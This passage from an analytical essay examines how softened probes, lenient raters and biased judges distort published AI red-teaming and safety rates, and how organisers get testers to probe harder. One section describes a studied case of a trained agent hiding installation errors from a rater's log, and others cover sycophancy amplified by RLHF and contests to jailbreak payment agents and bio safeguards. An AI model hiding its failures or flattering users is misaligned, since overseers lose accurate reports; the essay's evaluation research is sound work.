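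US federal law also prohibits possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. Section 2252A of Title 18 offers a narrow defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defence suits someone who comes across an image by accident much better than a red-teamer, who might deliberately generate dozens and need colleagues to check them. An authorisation from the British government wouldn't protect the same company's testers in California.

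## How soft tests and generous marks distort the figures

A developer that can't legally test for illegal images can say so beside its results, but softened probes and generous marks rarely come with such a note. Some arithmetic shows how far these two distortions can move a published violation rate and when their effects cancel out.

### From true violations to recorded ones

Suppose a company sends 1,000 probes and 70 of the outputs are violations. Its raters forgive some of these and overlook others, so they catch only 60%, or 42. They also flag 1% of the 930 harmless outputs, which adds about nine. The company records 51 violations and reports a rate of 5.1% instead of 7%.

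If p is the share of probes that produce a violation, the general formula is:

observed rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of violations that raters catch, here 60%. Charity, leniency and missed errors all lower it. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that raters pass, here 99%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to attack success rates.

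False alarms matter more as a model gets safer. If only ten of the 1,000 outputs were violations, the same raters would catch six of them and wrongly flag another ten, and the company would report 1.6% instead of 1%. The two errors cancel when missed violations equal false alarms, or (1 − Se)p = (1 − Sp)(1 − p), which for these raters happens at a true rate of 2.4%. Below that rate, the reported figure is too high even though the raters miss 40% of violations.

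The lenient expert and the weak rater from the signal detection example each catch half of all violations. If 7% of outputs are violations, the expert would record a rate of 5.6% and the weak rater 32%, because the weak rater flags many more harmless outputs.

Automated judges can also flag too much. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, estimated its judge's sensitivity and specificity and found that the judge reported too many violations.

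### Adding the probes that testers left out

The equation takes p as given, but p depends on which probes the testers send. Suppose hard probes should make up 20% of a test. The model fails 30% of the hard probes and 2% of the mild ones, so the true rate is:

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 2% = 7.6%

If the testers soften most of the hard probes, so that only 2% of the probes they send are hard, the rate falls:

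0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.6%

Raters who catch 60% of violations and raise no false alarms then reduce the measured rate to 1.5%. The company reports a fifth of the true rate, although nobody has lied or miscounted.

| | Raters catch every violation | Raters catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% hard probes | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 2% hard probes | 2.6% | 1.5% |

In this example, correcting the mix of probes would bring the published figure closer to the truth than correcting the raters would, because the model fails 30% of hard probes but only 2% of mild ones. If those rates were 5% and 4%, the mix would hardly matter and the company should spend its money on better raters.

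A test can also be harder than what it is meant to represent. If half the probes were hard, the rate would be 16%. OpenAI's warning that its main safety tests don't represent ordinary use is about this kind of error.

The choice of 20% is a decision about what the test stands for, and there are several defensible answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest weighting each kind of request by how often it occurs in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the total and sexual ones 5.93%. Multiplying the share the model didn't refuse by the share of real use gives about one self-harm request in 90,000 and one sexual request in 110. (The paper's table gives a lower result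 for sexual content, about one in 830, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

Weighting by frequency suits a company that wants to know what its ordinary users will see. It works poorly for weapons advice, because very few people ask for it and a single useful answer could do enormous harm. A company worried about attackers would need to know what they send, but Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

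Mild probes can produce a high violation rate if the marking counts every compliant answer as a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, which had counted a compliant answer as a successful attack. Some of the prompts asked for help such as tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the equation, this marking has very low specificity, which made the models look much less safe than they were.

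### A safety prompt under live attack

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study contains a case in which the difficulty of the probes may have changed the result. The company had earlier tried the simple safety measure of showing a model 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each conversation. Its researchers had tested this on static prompts, a fixed list of texts that nobody adapts to the model's replies. The examples seemed to reduce toxic output, especially from the largest model.

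Ganguli and colleagues then had crowdworkers attack models with and without the safety prompt. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no discernible difference between the two. The reward model's harm scores also showed little difference, and among the largest models, the one without the prompt scored as less harmful.

The researchers called the first result surprising and suggested that the static prompts might have been less adversarial than live attackers.

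This could happen if, for example, a safety measure cut the violation rate on mild probes from 2% to 1% but had no effect on hard ones. On the test with 2% hard probes, the overall violation rate would fall from 2.6% to 1.6%, a reduction of more than a third. On the test with 20% hard probes, it would fall from 7.6% to 6.8%, a change that could easily go undetected in a noisy experiment.

There are other explanations. The static tests measured toxic language, while the crowdworkers also tried to get advice on lying, cheating and violence. The workers could also keep adjusting their messages. Their ratings agreed only modestly with those of later reviewers, which would make a small benefit harder to detect. The reward model had also been trained on attacks on the largest model with the safety prompt, so it may have been better at detecting that model's faults. Separating these explanations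 would require giving the static tests and the crowdworkers' messages to the same models and having the same raters score the outputs.

The case is direct evidence from red-teaming that a safety measure can look good on one set of probes and useless on another. It doesn't show that reluctant testers cause such differences, because the static prompts came from a published collection, not from testers who held back.

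### When testers find nothing

A company that finds no violations in 300 independent probes can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the rate were p, the chance of finding no violations would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1% and lower when p is higher.

The rule of three is a statisticians' shortcut that divides three by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported more than 30 operations without complications.

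The rule covers only the kind of probe that the testers sent. If all 300 were mild, the 1% limit applies to mild probes, and the company has no results at all for the hard fifth of the test. The limit for the whole test is therefore:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 100% = 20.8%

The 300 results don't rule out the model failing every hard probe, though nobody expects it to. The company could lower the limit to 6.8% by assuming that the model fails at most 30% of hard probes, but it would need other evidence for that. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test sets no limit on how often the model causes harm in use.

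*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how medical researchers can apply the rule to subgroups, such as sex or age group. AI companies could do the same for different kinds of probe. If a company sends 240 mild probes and 60 hard ones and finds no violations, the limits are 1.25% for the mild probes and 5% for the hard ones. Publishing both would show readers how much less the company knows about the hard ones.

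Probes that resemble each other also count for less than they seem to. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of probes = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of probes, m is the number in each group of similar probes, and ρ is how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 probes come from 12 templates with 25 versions each and ρ is 0.1, they give about as much information as 88 independent probes, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. This approximation shows how much information can be lost when crowdworkers reuse attack templates, as some of Anthropic's did to finish faster.

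A clean record may also mean that raters missed violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse events when a report lists none, as well as how many patients took part. If 300 probes produce no recorded violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1% if raters catch every violation, 1.7% if they catch 60%, and 5% if they catch 20%.

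Readers can make this adjustment only if someone has measured what the raters catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check the work of transaction agents, describes a judge that found about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and reported a 0% failure rate in one batch. The paper argues that without separate checks by people, readers can't use that 0% to set any limit on the true failure rate.

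Sending more probes quickly becomes impractical for rare harms. Kaur calculates that if a model causes harm on 1% of probes, a test needs 299 probes to have less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. At 0.1% it needs 2,995 probes, and at 0.01% nearly 30,000.

Better attacks can be a more efficient solution. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign by skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a company thought its model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, one failed campaign would lower the probability that it was unsafe from 50% to 10%. If an unsafe model failed 0.1% of the prompts on a fixed list and a safe one failed 0.05%, the company would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence. But the campaign has to succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it also succeeded against 85% of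 safe models, a failed campaign would lower the probability only to 40%.

### Comparing one model with another

Many readers care less about a model's exact violation rate than about whether it is safer than another model. Generous marking sometimes leaves that comparison intact. Suppose one model's true rate is 10% and another's is 5%, and raters catch 60% of the violations from each without raising false alarms. The reported rates are then 6% and 3%. Both are too low, but the first is still twice the second.

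In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), the AI judge missed a substantial number of the answers that followed a state's position, but rarely flagged an answer that didn't. The paper therefore treats its overall rate of 10.91% as a minimum, but still relies on its comparisons between conditions.

The ratio between two models' violation rates stays accurate only if raters raise few false alarms and miss the same share of violations from each model. If raters also flag 2% of harmless outputs, the reported rates become 7.8% and 4.9%, and the first model no longer looks twice as bad.

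If a judge's error rates differ between two systems, their measured attack success rates can differ even when their true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems produce violations half the time. The judge catches 76% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its other responses. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. A company that checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

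Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report of a similar problem with a real model, Claude 2.1. Two automated judges often mistook its unusual way of replying safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Human raters might make the opposite mistake with a model that surrounds harmful details with warnings, as the family phone plan reply did.

Softened probes can reverse the ranking of two models even when both receive the same probes and every mark is correct. For example, if model X handles mild probes very well but hard ones poorly, and model Y performs more evenly, softened probes can rank X above Y even though Y would rank higher on the original, harder probes.

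| | Fails hard probes | Fails mild probes | Rate with 20% hard probes | Rate with 2% hard probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 2% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| Model Y | 10% | 4% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Model X looks safer than model Y on the softened test but is less safe on the intended one, so a company that used the softened test to choose between them would release the less safe model.

### Capability scores

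Generous marks make a model look more capable, because raters accept wrong answers as right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies to human raters.

| True share of right answers | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
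| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. A model that improves from 50% to 90% would seem to have gained 24 points instead of 40. If the judge never rejected a right answer, every imperfect model would score too high, but the weakest would still gain the most because they give more wrong answers that the judge could accept.

Soft questions and generous marks both inflate scores on an ordinary capability test. They have opposite effects on a test of dangerous capability, such as whether a model can explain how to make a poison. Soft questions may never reveal what the model can do, while a rater who accepts useless instructions will make it look more dangerous than it is.

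### When charity cancels in preference ratings

Reward models predict a rater's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding half a point to both scores therefore doesn't change the prediction.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites an earlier proof that even unlimited preference choices by fully informed raters determine the answers' scores only up to an added constant. If both answers in every pair broke the rules, the reward model could learn which was less bad but not that all of them were unacceptable, so a model can win most of its comparisons and still be unsafe.

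A rater who is equally generous to both answers can still raise one score more than the other. Suppose a correct answer deserves a score of 2 and a faulty one a score of 1, so that a careful rater prefers the correct answer 73% of the time. If a charitable rater deducts only half as much for faults, the faulty answer rises to 1.5 while the correct one stays at 2, and the rater prefers the correct answer only 62% of the time. This resembles the translation results, where crowdworkers raised the scores of machine translations much more than those of the best human translation.

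A bonus makes the most difference when answers are close in quality. In the earlier example, half a point for a famous brand raised an answer's share of wins from 50% to 62%. If the answer already won 88% of the time, the same bonus would raise its share only to 92%. Leading models often differ only slightly, so their order on a leaderboard is easier to distort than the gap between a strong model and a weak one. On the chess-style scale that some leaderboards use, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, half a point in the formula is worth about 87 points.

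### How a reward model learns the bonus

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers and give half a point extra to whichever sounds more confident. They choose the confident answer about 622 times. The reward model's penalty is lowest when it predicts a 62% chance that raters will choose the confident answer, so training pushes the two answers' scores half a point apart. The reward model cannot distinguish the raters' extra half point from a real difference in quality.

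Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that raters' errors tend to average out if they are independent and centred on the right answer, but a persistent shift in one direction remains. The paper is about raters under prolonged stress and offers a hypothesis without any rating data, but its statistical point applies equally to shared charity. If raters typically add half a point out of charity, the average of ten thousand ratings will still be about half a point too high.

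*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if many of the chosen answers are polite or detailed, a Bradley–Terry reward model may give more weight to politeness and detail even for requests where they don't matter.

Training a chatbot on these scores can greatly enlarge a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to:

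old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot initially gives the confident answer half the time and an equally good, cautious one the other half. Raters mildly prefer the confident answer, so the reward model scores it half a point higher. With β at 1, training raises the confident answer's share to 62%. With β at 4 the share reaches 88%, and at 10 it is more than 99%.

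The effect is smaller if the chatbot rarely gave such answers to begin with. With β at 4, a confident answer that started at 1% would reach only 7%. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement with users' false beliefs higher than correction. Their experiments don't show whether charity towards other faults produces gaps as large.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

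Raters sometimes can't see the fault. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads only its log. If an installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add a command that hides such messages. The rater then sees nothing about that installation and has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a trusting rater gives a skipped installation 0 points, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −10, because hidden faults are harder to repair. On seeing a silent log, the rater might put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%. The log then seems worth −1, four points better than an open failure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater would choose the silent log over the honest error message 98% of the time. The reward model would learn to favor hiding errors, which the rater considers the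 worst of the three outcomes.

Honesty would score as well as concealment only if the rater suspected a hidden failure at least half the time. A rater who trusts the log is reading it charitably, but reading it more carefully wouldn't help, because the error isn't in it.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of the researchers' examples, a successful installation normally prints no message. If a rater assumes the lack of a message means the agent skipped the work, the agent will learn to print long, unnecessary logs as proof of effort.

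Lang and colleagues prove that when the best behaviour isn't the one that looks best to the rater, an agent trained on the rater's judgements will lead the rater to overestimate its work more than the best agent would, give up real performance to stop the rater from underestimating it, or do both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

The proof assumes unlimited ratings and raters who choose according to a fixed formula. The experiments were tiny simulations with artificial raters, so they show that the mechanism works as described but not how often it affects commercial models. In three of four simulated cases, the agent learned the best behaviour once the training took account of what the rater could see. That required knowing exactly what the rater believed about a silent log, which would be hard for a company to establish with real people.

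### Numbers that companies rarely publish

To correct a published rate, readers need to know what the raters miss and how the probes compare with those the test is meant to represent, but they seldom get either. Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies of attacks on language models rarely assess their judges separately for each model, let alone report the results. *ScopeBench* is an exception, but it treats its corrected rate only as a secondary check.

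Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% stated which risks they left out. Most (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, and the benchmarks typically gave no margin of error. Only 36 distinguished more severe harm from less severe harm, so in most of the others a rude joke could count the same as a working recipe for poison.

Public documents sometimes omit even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine such documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both violations and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of them were harmful. Each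 of the four prompts could have produced one to five harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

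## Getting testers to probe harder

When a model fails hard probes far more often than mild ones, getting testers to send more hard probes may help a company more than finding stricter raters. Organisers have tried assigning topics, offering prizes, recruiting different people and automating the worst work. Two DeepMind studies provide direct evidence on assigned topics in red-teaming, but some of the evidence on prizes comes from other kinds of software. Most proposals for looking after testers are untested.

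### One rule per conversation

In 2022 Anthropic let its crowdworkers choose their own topics, while DeepMind assigned topics to its testers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each tester saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, then recorded whether it had. Assigning rules helps when testers would otherwise overlook a topic or keep returning to an easy one.

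The researchers tested the method on the simpler chatbot they had started from. In 538 conversations, testers tried to make it break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to get it to say anything harmful, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. Other raters then checked all the conversations against every rule. Testers with a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than testers with the general instruction. The difference was especially noticeable for financial advice, which testers with the general instruction seldom thought of even though it was on their list. Testers given a list of ten forbidden areas may therefore ignore several of them.

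The comparison is biased towards assigned rules, because a tester trying to break one particular rule should break it more often than a tester with a dozen to choose from. It doesn't show that assignment produced more violations overall, or worse ones. At least 19 of the open-ended conversations, between 3% and 4%, exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. A company that assigned a rule for every conversation would have missed these harms, so it makes sense to leave some conversations open-ended.

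### Instructions generated from a template

Two years later Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, used software to generate the instructions for each conversation. The software filled in a template with up to five settings:

- the rule to break
- how aggressively to attack (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- the topic, which testers chose themselves but had to settle before they began
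- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a company's own model, averaging about 16 turns. The researchers paid for time rather than finished tasks, so testers had no financial reason to rush. Testing took 1,614 hours and marking took 1,622, or roughly 12 minutes each per conversation. Weidinger and colleagues say that the generated instructions add no cost. That's plausible, since filling in a template takes little work, but their study had no comparison group with open-ended instructions.

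The aggressiveness setting is the most relevant to softened probes, because a tester told to attack hard has less reason to ask a gentle question. But the paper doesn't report whether testers on the high setting wrote harsher messages than those on the low one, so it doesn't show that the instruction worked.

It does report on coverage. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's 2022 study, the 2023 DEF CON event and a set that real users had flagged as bad. Software sorted them into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers labelled the subjects. The table gives the three largest clusters for each source.

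| Source | Three most common subjects | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine and wellness | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and account security | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice; images and software; refusals and AI training | 55% |

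The paper's abstract claims that STAR improves coverage, but the caption to its map of the conversations describes the coverage as "similar" to that of the other exercises. These counts support the caption. STAR's conversations were at least as concentrated as the others, but on subjects the organisers had chosen, which is useful to a company with a particular worry. The exercises also differed in their testers, models and dates, so the template may not explain all the difference.

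In all three exercises, the mix of topics differed from that of users' complaints. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but only 1% of STAR's. Generated instructions can direct testers only to problems that someone thought to include in the template.

Detailed instructions also leave fewer conversations for each combination of settings. If a company has 20 rules, three levels of aggressiveness and five kinds of use, there are 300 combinations, and 8,360 conversations would give each one about 28. If a combination produced no violations in 28 independent conversations, its true violation rate could still be as high as 10%. The company can pool results across settings, but then it loses some of the detail. Weidinger and colleagues add that people can absorb only so many settings at once, and that experts may do better treating the instructions as suggestions.

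### Testers from the groups under attack

STAR also tested whether people are better at attacking a model when the target is their own demographic group. The researchers expected group members to know the stereotypes and insults that real abusers use. They assigned about half the attacks on each group to its members and half to other people.

Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule of any kind in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Success rates don't measure how realistic the attacks were, so members may still have written better probes. But a company would need a stronger reason than these figures to ask people to write abuse about themselves.

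Group membership made a clearer difference to rating. Members judged that the model had broken the hate speech or stereotype rule in 45% of their ratings, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) If a company can recruit only a few people from a group, they may be more useful as raters than as testers.

### Prizes for finding failures

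A prize gives testers a reason to continue after a refusal or try a topic they would rather avoid. It can also encourage them to look for the fastest way to earn it.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost encountered this problem in *Beat the Machine* (2011), which tested software that screened web pages for hate speech. They offered crowdworkers up to 50 cents for each page the software misclassified. Workers sent in harmless pages it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted the software was wrong.

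The researchers then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and paid workers more when the software had been more confident in its wrong answer. Under these rules, 27% of the pages submitted for the hate speech test exposed an error. The usual check, a random sample spread evenly across the software's confidence scores, found errors in 9%. The software had been completely certain in a quarter of the errors workers found.

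Attenberg and colleagues compared their final design with random sampling, not with the flat bounty, so the figures don't show how much the graded payments helped. Graded payments would also be harder to set for a chatbot. The screening software gave every page a confidence score, but no such number exists for how harmful a chatbot's reply is. An organiser would have to define levels of severity in advance and have people judge each claim.

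Even then, some competitors may prefer easy finds. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), a paper by the organisers of a software security contest, reports that some teams pursued easy or duplicate bugs even though the incentives favoured harder and unique ones. OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for its models in an early ChatGPT contest and received more than 1,500 submissions. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), OpenAI found few safety problems that its internal testers hadn't already noticed, but it learned which kinds of attack were most common.

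Later contests have combined several kinds of reward. A 2025 competition to make AI agents misbehave, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies, had a prize pool of $171,800. Competitors could win money for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to succeed (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Rewards for number and speed favour easy targets, while rewards for a first success give competitors a reason to attack something nobody has beaten. Gray Swan, the security company whose platform hosted the competition, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

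*APort Vault* (2026) describes a smaller contest in which people tried to persuade an AI payment agent to make forbidden transfers. Their effort varied with the size of the prize.

| Level | Prize | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tutorial) | None | 709 |
| 2 (tutorial) | None | 938 |
| 3 | $500 | 578 |
| 4 | $1,000 | 1,293 |
| 5 | $5,000 | 853 |

Nobody won the $5,000 prize for level 5, the hardest level. That level received more attempts than the $500 level but fewer than an unpaid tutorial, so money was not the only motive. Some people may have given up on level 5 because it looked hopeless. The contest ran for about five months, but almost 98% of the attempts came in the first week, which suggests that an unclaimed prize doesn't keep people trying for long.

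OpenAI has tried to exclude easy finds. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat the model's safeguards on all ten biological and chemical questions in a set with a single prompt. Paying only the first winner weakens the incentive. If ten equally good teams compete and one is sure to win, each can expect $2,500 on average. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its biology bounty would become an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. Applicants have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement.

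This design rewards only a serious failure that the company has defined in advance. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of safety unless readers know how many people tried and for how long, and it is no evidence about other dangers. Prizes probably overcome laziness better than disgust, since someone who can't bear a topic can enter a different contest.

### Recruiting a wider range of testers

Companies can also recruit people who know things their own staff don't. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, discuss the criticism that in-house teams are too alike and rely too much on the developer's own categories of harm. They propose opening red-teaming to the public. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise that was run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and open to any adult living in the US. The organisers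 chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference. In a third, run with Singapore's government, testers looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that these events produced meaningful results, but they don't report the number of violations or compare the testers with an in-house team. The NIST exercise also covered mild topics. Testers tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. Its popularity is therefore little evidence of whether a broad public would take on the worst topics. The case for variety is easier to make in Singapore's exercise, because people can't write convincing probes in a language they don't speak.

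Specialists fill a different gap in knowledge, such as which steps in making a poison are difficult. They also tend to get more time. In their 2024 review of six exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers and event visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two companies described six or seven months of testing before release. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, a combination that might make testers less likely to choose easy topics. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowds but not what experts cost, so it is hard to tell which is better value.

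*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft is trying to widen its pool of testers through an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. These testers still need freedom to use what they know, because a regional expert who is given a list of harms written in Seattle may test little that an employee there couldn't.

### Recording what testers decline

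Both DeepMind studies let people opt out of upsetting work. For Sparrow, testers could skip any task or rule without penalty, and the company limited how much data it collected on sensitive rules. It raised those limits only if people reported no ill effects.

After probing for harmful language, testers reported in only 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without such language. Among people who only rated finished conversations, 13 of 209 (6.2%) reported this. Raters had to read a conversation before deciding whether to skip it, so skipping protected them less. One participant pointed out that even being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting. A company could reduce both problems by asking people privately, before work starts, which broad topics they want to avoid.

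This kind of protection also leaves less evidence about the worst topics. DeepMind collected 284 ratings for the rule against sexual aggression and 4,302 for the rule against claiming to have feelings. Sparrow did no better than earlier versions on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice, and Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because they had less data for those rules. Their counts support this only weakly, because medical and legal advice each had more than 1,000 ratings, and sexual aggression, which had the fewest, isn't among the five areas without improvement.

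When a tester opts out of a probe, the organiser can avoid a gap by recording the opt-out and giving the probe to somebody else. None of these studies tested this. For example, a company might plan 1,000 probes, 200 of them hard, for the earlier model that fails 30% of hard probes and 2% of mild ones. If testers decline 60 of the hard probes and send mild ones instead, the violation rate falls from 7.6% to 5.9%. If other testers send those 60 hard probes in place of the mild ones, the rate returns to 7.6%.

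If no tester will take the declined probes, the company can still weight the 140 hard probes it has as a fifth of the test. This also gives 7.6%, but that estimate holds only if the declined probes were no harder than the rest. They probably were harder, since people tend to decline the worst ones, so reassigning them is better than adjusting the figures.

Testers may not use an opt-out if they think the record will count against them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that monitoring testers' well-being can become entangled with workplace surveillance, and that bad findings could expose an employer to legal liability. To track coverage, a company needs to know only which probes testers declined, but in a team of three, everyone may be able to guess who declined them.

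Reassignment also shifts the burden to other testers, and if the same hardened colleague receives every declined probe, most of it falls on that person. Rotation spreads the burden, but it exposes more people to the material and moves them on just as they become good at the work. Whether rotation is better depends on how quickly distress builds up, which none of these studies measured.

Pendse and colleagues propose supporting testers with practices adapted from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. One is de-roling, in which testers deliberately step out of the malicious character after a session. They also recommend more secure employment and presenting the work as part of a mission to protect people. These ideas are sensible but untested on red-teamers, and making testers feel better may not make their probes harsher. In the virtual Milgram experiment, the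 group that reported less stress probably gave stronger hints.

Two other measures might help with both. Practitioners interviewed for *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that writing through a third-person character gave them some distance from the material, which might make an ugly message easier to write because the words belong to the character. One of Sparrow's testers felt bad about things they had typed and wanted the researchers to know they didn't believe what they wrote. DeepMind then changed the instructions to say that it understood conversations might not reflect a tester's beliefs. The change took almost no effort and removed a reason to hold back, though the researchers don't report whether the probes became harsher.

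### Using machines for the worst topics

A machine can write thousands of abusive messages without becoming distressed, which is a strong reason to use one for the testing that distresses people most. Automated testing can also be fast. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a system with more than 45 attack strategies that completed a small case study in about three hours. The researchers acknowledge that no fixed set of strategies can be complete, and they didn't compare the system's choices with human experts' choices.

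Sending more messages doesn't necessarily produce more varied attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) examines attackers trained by reinforcement learning, some of which earn extra reward for diversity. Those attackers could earn it by rewording a few basic strategies, and their estimated coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. Anthropic's crowdworkers similarly reworded their template for insults.

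People also still have to read at least some of the results. In their 2026 simulation, Feffer and colleagues read AI-written attacks that included accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Automation spares testers from inventing such material, but reading it can be upsetting too, as Sparrow's raters reported. An automated judge could do most of the reading, but it may share the biases of the model under test. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* adds that automation can make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from support for the people who do it.

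Automating the probes doesn't remove legal limits either, since a model can produce an illegal image whether the request comes from a person or from software. Where testing is lawful, machines could reasonably send most of the severe probes while a few willing and well-supported people look for strategies the machines missed. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar division for STAR, in which automated tools explore the combinations of settings while people choose the risks and handle borderline cases.

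### Publishing what testers left out

However a company divides the work, some topics will get little or no testing. Feffer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that reports identify major risk areas that testers knowingly left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when testers had limited access or resources.

A company could publish its instructions with a short table showing what happened to the probes. Here is part of such a table for an imaginary exercise.

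| Topic | Probes assigned | Sent by first tester | Declined, then sent by another | Never sent | Tester hours | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert surveillance | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Hate speech | 40 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Illegal images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested (no legal authorisation) |

Testers sent 32 of the 40 self-harm probes and recorded two violations, a rate of about 6%. The rate for all 40 would be 5% if the model had passed the eight unsent probes and 25% if it had failed them all. Readers can calculate that range only if the company publishes the number of unsent probes.

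The table would be easy to produce if the company recorded assignments and refusals from the start. It wouldn't show whether testers softened the probes they sent, so someone would also need to compare a sample of the messages with the assignments. Publishing a list of untested topics might help attackers decide where to look, so a company worried about this could publish only the totals and give the details to a regulator. Managers might also discourage testers from refusing so that the table looks better, so the company should state how testers could decline and whether declining affected their pay.

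## Stricter rating and statistical correction for leniency

Harder probes do little good if raters pass the violations they produce. A company can design the rating task to leave less room for charity and leniency. It can also measure how strict its raters are and correct the published figures accordingly. DeepMind's STAR study tried some of these ideas in red-teaming. Most of the other evidence comes from people or AI models rating material such as summaries, code and essays.

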